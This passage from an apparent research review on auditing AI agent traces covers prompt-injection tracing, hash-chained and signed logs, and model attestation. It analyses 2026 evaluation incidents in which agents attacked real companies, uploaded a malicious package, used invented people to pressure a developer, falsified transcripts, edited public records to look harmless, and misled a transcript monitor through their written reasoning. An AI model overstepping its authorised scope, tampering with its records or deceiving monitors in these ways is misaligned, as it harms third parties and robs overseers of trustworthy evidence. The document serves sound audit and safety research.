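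AgentTracer would probably also miss the false cancellation. The employee asked the agent to deal with the mail, and emailing the warehouse to stop a cancelled order is within that request, so there might be no tool call to mark. Attacks that pass through stored memory seem easier to trace. In a small test of 45 cases that crossed from one session to another, an extended version of AgentTracer found the entry point more than 85% of the time.

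### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Written reasoning can connect calls that share no data. In one example from Yao and colleagues, an attack makes an agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its own memory. The second call has no parameters, so it contains no data linking it to the first. When the researchers replaced AgentTracer's graph with the order of the calls, the share of entry points it found fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack calls fell from 90% to 59%. Some of this drop may come from treating neighbouring calls as related, so it doesn't measure the value of the reasoning alone.

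The reasoning is text the model produced, not a measurement of the process that selected the action, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a declaration by the agent. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a remembered item it never mentions. Yao and colleagues accept that reasoning may be unfaithful, and use a stated decision only if it matches a successful tool call. A match confirms that the agent did what it wrote it would do, but not that it acted for the stated reason.

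Reasoning can also mislead an auditor even when it accurately reflects what the model relied on. If a stranger's email falsely claims that the employee approved the transfer, the assistant may write that it is sending the record because the employee approved it. An auditor who read only this explanation would believe it, but the employee's own messages would show that they hadn't approved the transfer.

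If the reasoning never mentions the stranger's email, this is weak evidence that the email had no influence. Reasoning is more useful for deciding what to check, such as which emails to remove when replaying a run with hundreds of calls. If the assistant still sends the record after the suspected email is removed, that email wasn't necessary for the leak, even if the reasoning made it seem so.

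## Protecting a trace against alteration and omission

A trace can contain every field an auditor needs and still be false. Suppose the office assistant's trace shows that the employee approved the email that leaked a customer's record. If the company keeps its traces in an ordinary database, an administrator could have added that approval after the customer complained. The assistant could also have added it if it can write to the folder where the harness stores its logs.

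Protecting a trace against alteration and omission matters little to developers who use it to fix their own agents. It matters more in an audit, as Wang and colleagues point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, because one party produces the trace and another has to rely on it.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues set five conditions for an audit, one of which is intact evidence, and rank records by how well they meet that condition. The last column of the table adds what the record's owner could still do without an outsider noticing.

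| Level | Protection | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | No way to verify the record | Change anything |
| Append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Whatever the owner can make the storage allow |
| Hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | Rebuild the whole chain |
| Signed | A secret key signs entries or batches of entries | Rebuild the chain and sign it again, if the owner holds the key |

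The ranking is a rough guide, since much depends on who controls each part. An append-only store run by an independent firm may be better evidence against a company than a log signed with the company's own key. Nian and colleagues note that signing a record later can't show that nobody changed it earlier, so if a company starts signing its logs only after a customer complains, the signatures don't prove that its records of the leak are unaltered.

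### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice for audit logs, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose the trace of the leak has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

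| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads an email from an unknown sender | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | A reviewer blocks an email containing the customer's record | 3fa1 | 9c04 |
| 3 | The assistant sends the record as an attachment | 9c04 | e27b |

The harness computes each entry's own hash from its content and the previous hash. The last hash, e27b, therefore depends on all three entries.

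Now someone changes "blocks" to "approves" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets 51d8 instead of the stored 9c04. If the forger also replaced the stored hash with 51d8, entry 2 would pass the check, but entry 3 would still list 9c04 as the previous hash. The forger could correct that too, but entry 3's own hash would then change from e27b to, say, b630. An auditor who sees only the finished log would find nothing wrong, but one who had earlier written down e27b would know that someone had changed the log, though not where.

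*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, uses a chain like this. Its checking program reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, an incorrect previous hash, or an incorrect hash for the entry itself. It also supplies the latest hash so that the company can store a copy elsewhere, called an anchor.

### What the chain misses

A chain connects only the events that reached the recorder. If the harness had never recorded the reviewer's block, entry 3 would follow directly from entry 1 and the chain would pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explicitly leaves completeness out of its system's goals for this reason.

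Someone can also delete entries from the end of the trace. If they delete entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and only a person who has entry 3 or its hash can tell that anything is missing.

A third gap is that a hash chain cannot detect entries that were false when written. Codex's reviewer falsely wrote that the user had approved a dangerous server, and a hash chain would have preserved that explanation unchanged. An attacker who takes over the recording machine can also write new false entries that pass every check.

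Finally, the owner can rebuild the entire chain with a different history. A signature prevents this only if the owner can't use the signing key. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes keeping the key in an isolated component that the agent's own software can't read. An attacker who takes control of the model then can't forge entries from before the breach, but later entries aren't guaranteed. Whether the design also prevents the owner from rebuilding the chain depends on who controls the isolated component.

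Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several of these weaknesses on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They tampered with it at ten positions and recorded how often their checks detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batch hashes | Chain, batch hashes and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
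| Present a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure means that the chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them, so it protected 9,999 of the 10,000 entries. The batch hashes, each covering 100 events, caught changes to the last entry in the test, but an owner who recomputed those hashes too could still hide a change. Detecting that requires a copy held by someone outside, which is also why only the anchor exposed a second version of the history.

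The researchers used a public blockchain as the anchor. They estimate that storing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. At one event per second, an intruder could have up to 100 seconds to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. Storing a hash for every ten events shortens this to ten seconds and raises the cost to about $23.

A company and its auditor don't need a blockchain if they have agreed in advance on a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be simpler and cheaper. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust.

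An anchor doesn't require publishing customers' data, because it contains only hashes. The company can encrypt the entries and give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. *aiAuthZ* also lets a company erase old content while keeping the hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor can confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the email that led to it.

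### The 8.3-millisecond result

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that extracts the text from each call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of dangerous content and applies the company's rules. The system then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs a record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain. Yuan, Su and Zhao measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is the figure Nian and colleagues cite.

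In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls through a local installation, the added delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, far less than a model takes to respond.

The 8.3-millisecond measurement covers extraction, the round trip to the checking service, classification and the rules. Yuan and colleagues don't list hashing and signing among the timed steps, but the hashing at least should add little. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event with the full set of protections took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. A company whose checking service runs in another data centre would probably have a delay longer than 8.3 milliseconds. Calls that need a person's approval can wait up to five minutes.

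Aegis also can't check or record a call that bypasses the software it is attached to. The low overhead is therefore good evidence that it is practical for companies to keep protected records of the calls they intercept, but it doesn't show that they intercept every call.

### How common protected traces are

Researchers rarely report such protections, and cost doesn't seem to be the reason. In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces, and the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared mentioned neither. Nian and colleagues similarly found protected records in only two of the approaches they reviewed. Without such protections, an outsider can trust a trace only as much as they trust the party holding it.

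Both findings concern what researchers wrote about their systems, so some systems may have protections that nobody described. Wang and colleagues also chose their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they could easily have missed commercial tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, for instance, describes a toolkit with append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call. *aiAuthZ* and *Agent Flight Recorder* appeared after the survey, so the gap may already be narrower among published designs, though these sources don't show how many companies have turned such logging on.

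### Sealing a statement to the run that produced it

A trace and a citation can both be genuine and still not match. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that a customer has cancelled an order and cites the customer's email. Someone could later attach that citation to a different statement, or replace the email with a newer version, without editing the trace.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that, after the agent answers, computes a hash covering the exact statement, the cited passage, the version of the source and the ordered steps of the run. The researchers tried 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a citation to another run, and the check detected 1,275. When they kept the citation and the trace as separate records, the check detected only 18% of the substitutions that moved a claim, compared with 99% when one hash covered both.

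Creating the sealed record took 0.19 milliseconds per run, checking it took 0.47, and rechecking the stored copy took 1.31. Rerunning the agent took 16.88 seconds. A company could therefore seal every run and rerun only the few that someone disputes.

The seal covers whatever the recorder wrote, so the method depends on a trustworthy recorder. A valid seal also doesn't show that the cited passage supports the statement. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 16 claims that shared words with the cited passage but weren't supported by it, and the basic check accepted all of them. The false cancellation from the web form would also get a valid seal, since the assistant did read that note.

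### Checking which model and software ran

A safety claim usually concerns a particular model, but a trace normally contains only the model name the provider reported. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling the customer, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or reducing reasoning effort. The auditor might then test one model while the office assistant runs on another.

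Hardware attestation is the lower-overhead way to check which program ran. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, some processors can run a program in an isolated region that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. According to *Agent-OSI* (2026), attestation typically adds a low, nearly constant delay to each call.

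The auditor learns which program ran but not whether it is safe, so someone still has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the same hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence also depends on the hardware and its manufacturer. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, which exclude some that AI companies use, such as Google's TPUs.

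Nguyen and Husain (2026) apply the same idea to an agent's configuration in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Before an agent acts, their software compares the agent's model, an approved tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. This comparison stopped all of their attempts to swap the model, and none were stopped without it. All their checks together added about 174 microseconds per request. But the test was a simulation in which one program both took the measurements and checked them, so it doesn't show that another organisation could trust the result.

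The alternative to trusted hardware is a mathematical proof. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An auditor sends an input and receives the output with a proof that the committed model produced it. These proofs are slow to generate.

| Source | Model | Time to generate a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
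| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), testing the older zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| Song | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time |

These times can't be used to rank the methods because the hardware and the exact guarantees differ. All these models are far smaller than the ones companies use for agents. Even at 450 seconds per proof, a run with 200 model calls would need 25 hours of computing. *NanoZK* therefore recommends such proofs for audits and spot checks rather than live conversation.

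Checking a random sample of the computation is much faster. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation and a fraction of a millisecond to open one sampled part. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it must include some of the model's weights, which a company that keeps its model secret may not accept.

Song's system also uses samples but hides the weights. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's guarantee also does not cover whether tool outputs are true. A valid proof could show that the right model produced the send-mail call, but not that the email it had read was real.

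### Records the agent cannot write to

A real incident has shown that traces need protection against the agent itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that agents in the incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale.

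A hash chain is little help if the agent can falsify an entry before the recorder hashes it. Evidence about an agent should therefore come from channels the agent can't write to. The recorder should run outside the agent's sandbox, observe tool calls where they execute, and use a signing key the agent can't reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest attesting the gateway that all calls pass through, so that an outsider can check that nobody has replaced it with a version that skips events.

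The mail server and customer database that the office assistant uses already keep their own logs. If the mail server's log shows fifteen messages sent for the assistant and the trace contains fourteen, the trace is missing an event that checking the chain alone would not reveal. This comparison works only if the assistant has no administrator access to either server. The company controls both logs, so in a dispute with a customer, the copy of the email in the recipient's mailbox is better evidence than either.

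## What transcripts showed in the 2026 evaluation incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents had attacked real people or organisations during security tests, without any attacker steering them. Both organisations had transcripts that included the models' written reasoning and could rerun the same models. A company investigating a leaked customer record would rarely have so much evidence, so the incidents are a good test of what investigators can learn from the records of a run.

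### How Anthropic found its incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag task, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

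The review missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic came across another set with internet access and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those in a second stage, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe:

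- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down.
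- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried and failed to end the task, and broke into a third party's machine.

The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it misses little. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. If there had been twenty more incidents, even that scan would almost certainly have found some of them, as long as its misses were independent. The misses may not be independent, since the July review missed a whole set of transcripts at once.

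### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt said that the models had no internet access, and in their reasoning the models mostly described the systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

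By 31 August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspected two alignment problems but still didn't know how far the models had realised they were on the real internet. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the first diagnosis. It now found biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written.

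Anthropic later studied the same three July transcripts with more methods, some of which require access to the model as well as the transcript.

### Close reading

The researchers began by reading the 1,881 actions in Mythos 5's transcript and the reasoning before them. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots looked like the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors.

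To find out whether the model could have recognised the evidence, the researchers showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies saw none of the earlier context, including the false statement about internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 some reason to doubt signs of a real connection, but it hardly justifies dismissing nearly every sign over many hours. Many of the steps, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, were also unlikely to be part of an exercise.

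Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning but left the messages, tool calls and results. An auditor could reduce this risk by judging the actions before reading the agent's explanation of them.

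### Follow-up questions

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence of a real connection had grown.

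Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Its stated beliefs therefore reflected something besides the evidence, which makes them a poor guide to what it would have reported to a supervisor.

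A serious limitation of this method is that the model's answers depend on how the question is worded. Opus 4.7 answered in 75% of samples that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had none. This shows that the model hadn't considered a fairly obvious question, which fits the charge of recklessness. But the follow-up question practically suggests its own answer, so the concession doesn't show that the model knew during the attack that it lacked authorisation.

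### Rerunning a transcript from a chosen point

Anthropic's reruns work like a replay of the office assistant's run without a suspect email:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful action.
2. They edit the evidence at that point, for example by adding a genuine security certificate to a tool output.
3. They let the model continue many times. If a continuation lasts several steps, another Claude model invents the tool outputs, so nothing reaches the internet.
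4. They compare how often the model takes the harmful action with and without the edit.

This measures what the model does, so it doesn't require the model to report its reasons honestly.

| Model | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but left its sandbox about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
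| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | It acted against the company in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read data |
| Research model | Identifying details changed to look fake | It stopped within ten actions in none of the reruns, instead of 5.5% |

The reruns suggest that attacks with similar actions had different explanations. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but a sign that it lacked permission did. Hints about the real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did.

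Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop when a reminder to attack only the named systems was recent. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its input, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue whatever it is already doing.

The reruns also removed most of the reassurance Anthropic had taken from the research model. The original transcript proved that the model could stop, but one run was almost no evidence of how often it would. In reruns that began where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the decisions were closely correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

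In another rerun, the instructions let the research model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A better test set-up would probably have prevented this attack, so the July diagnosis was partly right.

Reruns use edits and invented tool outputs, which can't reproduce the original environment exactly. The model also starts with its earlier misbehaviour in its input, which may be part of why it continues to misbehave. Language models classified most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every classification by hand. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

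### Internal activations

Finally, Anthropic looked for beliefs that the model didn't write down. One tool translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into a short text description. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that activations associated with words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called the environment simulated than in comparable text.

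These results could mean that the model had doubts it never expressed, but the first tool sometimes produces false statements, and the second scores only single words. Some descriptions also referred to the model "building a justification for continuing", which may just be an accurate summary of text in which the model argues for continuing. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. They were the only direct check on the model's internal state, so the evidence about what it believed is weak.

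### What one published transcript allows outsiders to check

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so readers can check the order of events, see whether the quoted passages are representative, and judge how strong the evidence of a real connection was. Another research group could give the tool outputs to a different model and compare its judgements with the 79%.

Outsiders can't reproduce the reruns or the study of activations without access to the model. They also can't check the other six runs, or the claim that 481 million transcripts contain no fifth incident. Anthropic chose the transcript that worried it most, so it probably wasn't choosing one to make itself look good. In July it said it would redact the transcript lightly and could not release others without exposing the affected organisations.

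METR has much wider access. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. The July plan also included permission to sample from the models, which METR would need for its own reruns.

### AISI's incident

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then searched the transcripts and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented people to press the maintainer to accept it.

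Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude the task had no permitted solution.

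The transcripts were essential for reconstructing what happened, but the alert came from a network alarm. The public record would have been a poor substitute for the transcripts, because the agent edited it to make its earlier activity look harmless after someone challenged its code.

In August, AISI left open how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. The agent called GitHub "genuinely real" in a line of reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, yet it apparently treated the developers there as part of the test. Asking only whether the agent knew it was on the real internet would have missed this distinction.

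### The October replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this question with reruns in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October. They started from the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code. They used the summary that the harness writes when a transcript gets too long, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. For each number of clarifications, they let the model continue 25 times with simulated tools. They also asked it directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

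With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 reruns, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns (12%). With so few reruns, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

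An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about the victim. In Anthropic's reruns, scope reminders had a similar effect, but a single line about the public internet also stopped the uploads. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put the line in the latest tool output and AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed.

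Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the project must be a trap because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, and they interpret this as motivated reasoning. That inference is a little too quick, because a model that usually concludes the maintainer is simulated will mostly produce arguments for that view,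 good or bad. Their better evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the bad arguments.

### Actions, beliefs and causes

The transcripts established what the agents did and in what order, though Anthropic corrected two details the day after its September assessment. PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several. The scale of the incidents is also fairly well established, as far as the searches can be trusted.

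It remains unsettled what the models believed, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The models' beliefs may not matter much for some decisions. A company deciding whether to give Mythos 5 internet access would mainly want to know that evidence of real victims didn't reduce the model's attacks.

The cause lies mostly in training, which a transcript doesn't record. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. However, it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises, some of which reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

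The incidents also can't show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, so both organisations built simulated security tasks to measure it.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst of these models in both tests, but the results for the newer models differ greatly between the two. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and the model that ran its scenarios tried to provoke misbehaviour. Neither test estimates how often the models misbehave in ordinary work, such as answering customers' mail.

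In Anthropic's scenarios, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the situation as fake in some way, and they were right. The results are hard to interpret because a model that correctly recognises a simulation may do no harm in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems sensible after these incidents, in which models described real targets as simulated and attacked them.

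XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Anthropic's comparison of training runs supports the training explanation. But in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may take the same actions as one that would behave well anyway, so an investigator can tell them apart from the transcript only if the model writes down its suspicion.

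## Whether safety claims need traces that outsiders can read

A company that buys the office assistant might read that it resisted 99% of hostile emails. The maker can check this figure against its traces, but the buyer usually can't. The argument for letting outsiders read the traces goes roughly as follows:

1. A safety claim is about how an agent behaves under a stated threat.
2. A summary figure doesn't show how the evaluators scored the runs or which runs they left out.
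3. Only records of the runs let someone else score them again.
4. Outsiders therefore need access to traces to check a safety claim.

The argument that safety claims need traces outsiders can read works well for measured attack success rates but less well for claims about an agent's design. It also leaves out that outsiders can sometimes run their own tests.

### Claims about design

Some safety claims concern what the software allows. If the maker says the office assistant can write only to the address on file, an auditor can read the code that enforces this limit and try to send a message somewhere else. A short program that makes misdirected emails impossible would be stronger evidence than a million transcripts without one. Similarly, a mathematician can recheck *Trident*'s theorem without seeing any runs.

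Traces still have a smaller role here, because they can help to reveal calls that went around the limit.

### What a summary figure leaves out

The second premise is hard to dispute for measured claims. Shaw cut one attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2% by rescoring the same runs. If a maker published its scoring program and its rules for excluding runs, buyers would know what the maker intended to count. They still wouldn't know whether the program worked, or whether the hostile emails ever reached the agent.

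An accurate summary can also mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example involving the speed of AI research rather than the safety of agents. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but one still below a factor of two. A confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the confidential version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

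Anthropic could partly defend its estimate, since it thought the figure was more likely too high than too low. But a buyer who reads that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded faces the same difficulty, because the rate could be 0.97% or 0.01%.

METR's own estimates also depend on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR published these alternatives, so readers can at least see how much the choices affect the result.

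### Running the agent again

The third premise is literally true, but an outsider can check a rate without rescoring anyone's runs. An auditor with access to the agent can test it with new attacks and a different scoring method. This requires no customer data, and the company can't mislead the auditor by selecting or altering old logs. Tests like this by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues overturned reassuring results. For a buyer who wants to know how often hostile emails succeed against today's assistant, a new test is probably better evidence than the maker's old transcripts.

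A new test can't explain a past event, though. If the assistant leaked a customer's record in March, the auditor needs the trace from March, because the maker may have changed the harness or retired the model since then. The reruns that Anthropic and AISI used to study their incidents started from the original transcripts, so they too depended on kept records.

A new test also produces another summary figure. If an auditor reports a rate of 3% where the maker reported 1%, the buyer has to trust the auditor's scoring instead of the maker's. The buyer can resolve the disagreement only if someone they trust can read the traces from at least one of the tests.

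The conclusion should therefore be narrower. Outsiders need the original traces to check claims about particular past runs, and either those traces or access to the same agent to check claims about rates. In both cases, whoever does the scoring should keep traces that others can examine.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A full trace of the assistant's work that morning contains customers' names, orders and complaints, which the customers never agreed to let an auditor read. It may also contain the maker's system prompt and the model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. A company may therefore have good reasons to withhold traces even if its agents are safe.

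Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the runs behind most published attack success rates, because evaluators invent the customers in those tests. For runs from real use, a company can redact the trace or have auditors read it under supervision. METR (2026) sorts the confidential information it receives into six levels, from public to available only within a small internal group.

Redaction has to preserve the information the auditor needs. If the company replaces every email address in a trace with the word "address", the auditor can't tell whether a record went to the right customer. Replacing each address with its own number would hide the customers' identities and still let the auditor compare recipients.

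Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, argue that a complete raw transcript is neither necessary nor always safe. They propose a much smaller record, which their software creates as follows:

1. Before a tool call runs, the agent fills in a form that gives the purpose of the call, the tool, the expected effect and any untrusted sources it relied on.
2. A server compares the form with facts it holds independently, such as what the user authorised and what the call actually contains.
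3. The server blocks the call if the form contradicts those facts, and sends it to a person if the form is uncertain or incomplete. A correct form gives the agent no extra authority, so the call still has to pass the ordinary permission checks.
4. The server saves a packet with the result of each comparison, the reasons for the decision and hashes of the evidence. The packet leaves out the emails, the customer records and the model's reasoning.

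For quantities, the server checks that the actual amount is no larger than the declared amount, and that the declared amount is no larger than the authorised one. Suppose the employee's request covers up to six customer records and the assistant declares that it will fetch one. If the call would fetch 400, the server blocks it.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the server let through none of the 96 calls they had designed to contain a serious contradiction. This shows that the software follows its own rules, but is weak evidence of how well those rules would work against attackers.

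An auditor could use such packets to check thousands of calls without reading any customer's mail. But the auditor would have to trust the facts on a server that the audited company controls. Zhu and Wang warn that short free-text summaries in the packets could still leak private information. They didn't test whether people can understand the packets.

A more basic limit is that the packets can only be used to answer questions their designers anticipated. Suppose an auditor decides that an attack should count as successful if it makes the assistant give the employee a false summary of an email. The auditor couldn't check for this using the packets, which record tool calls but not the summary. Rescoring is valuable largely because it lets people ask questions that the original evaluators didn't think of. The packets therefore seem well suited to monitoring an agent in daily use, but evaluators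 should keep complete transcripts of their tests.

### Attackers and future tests

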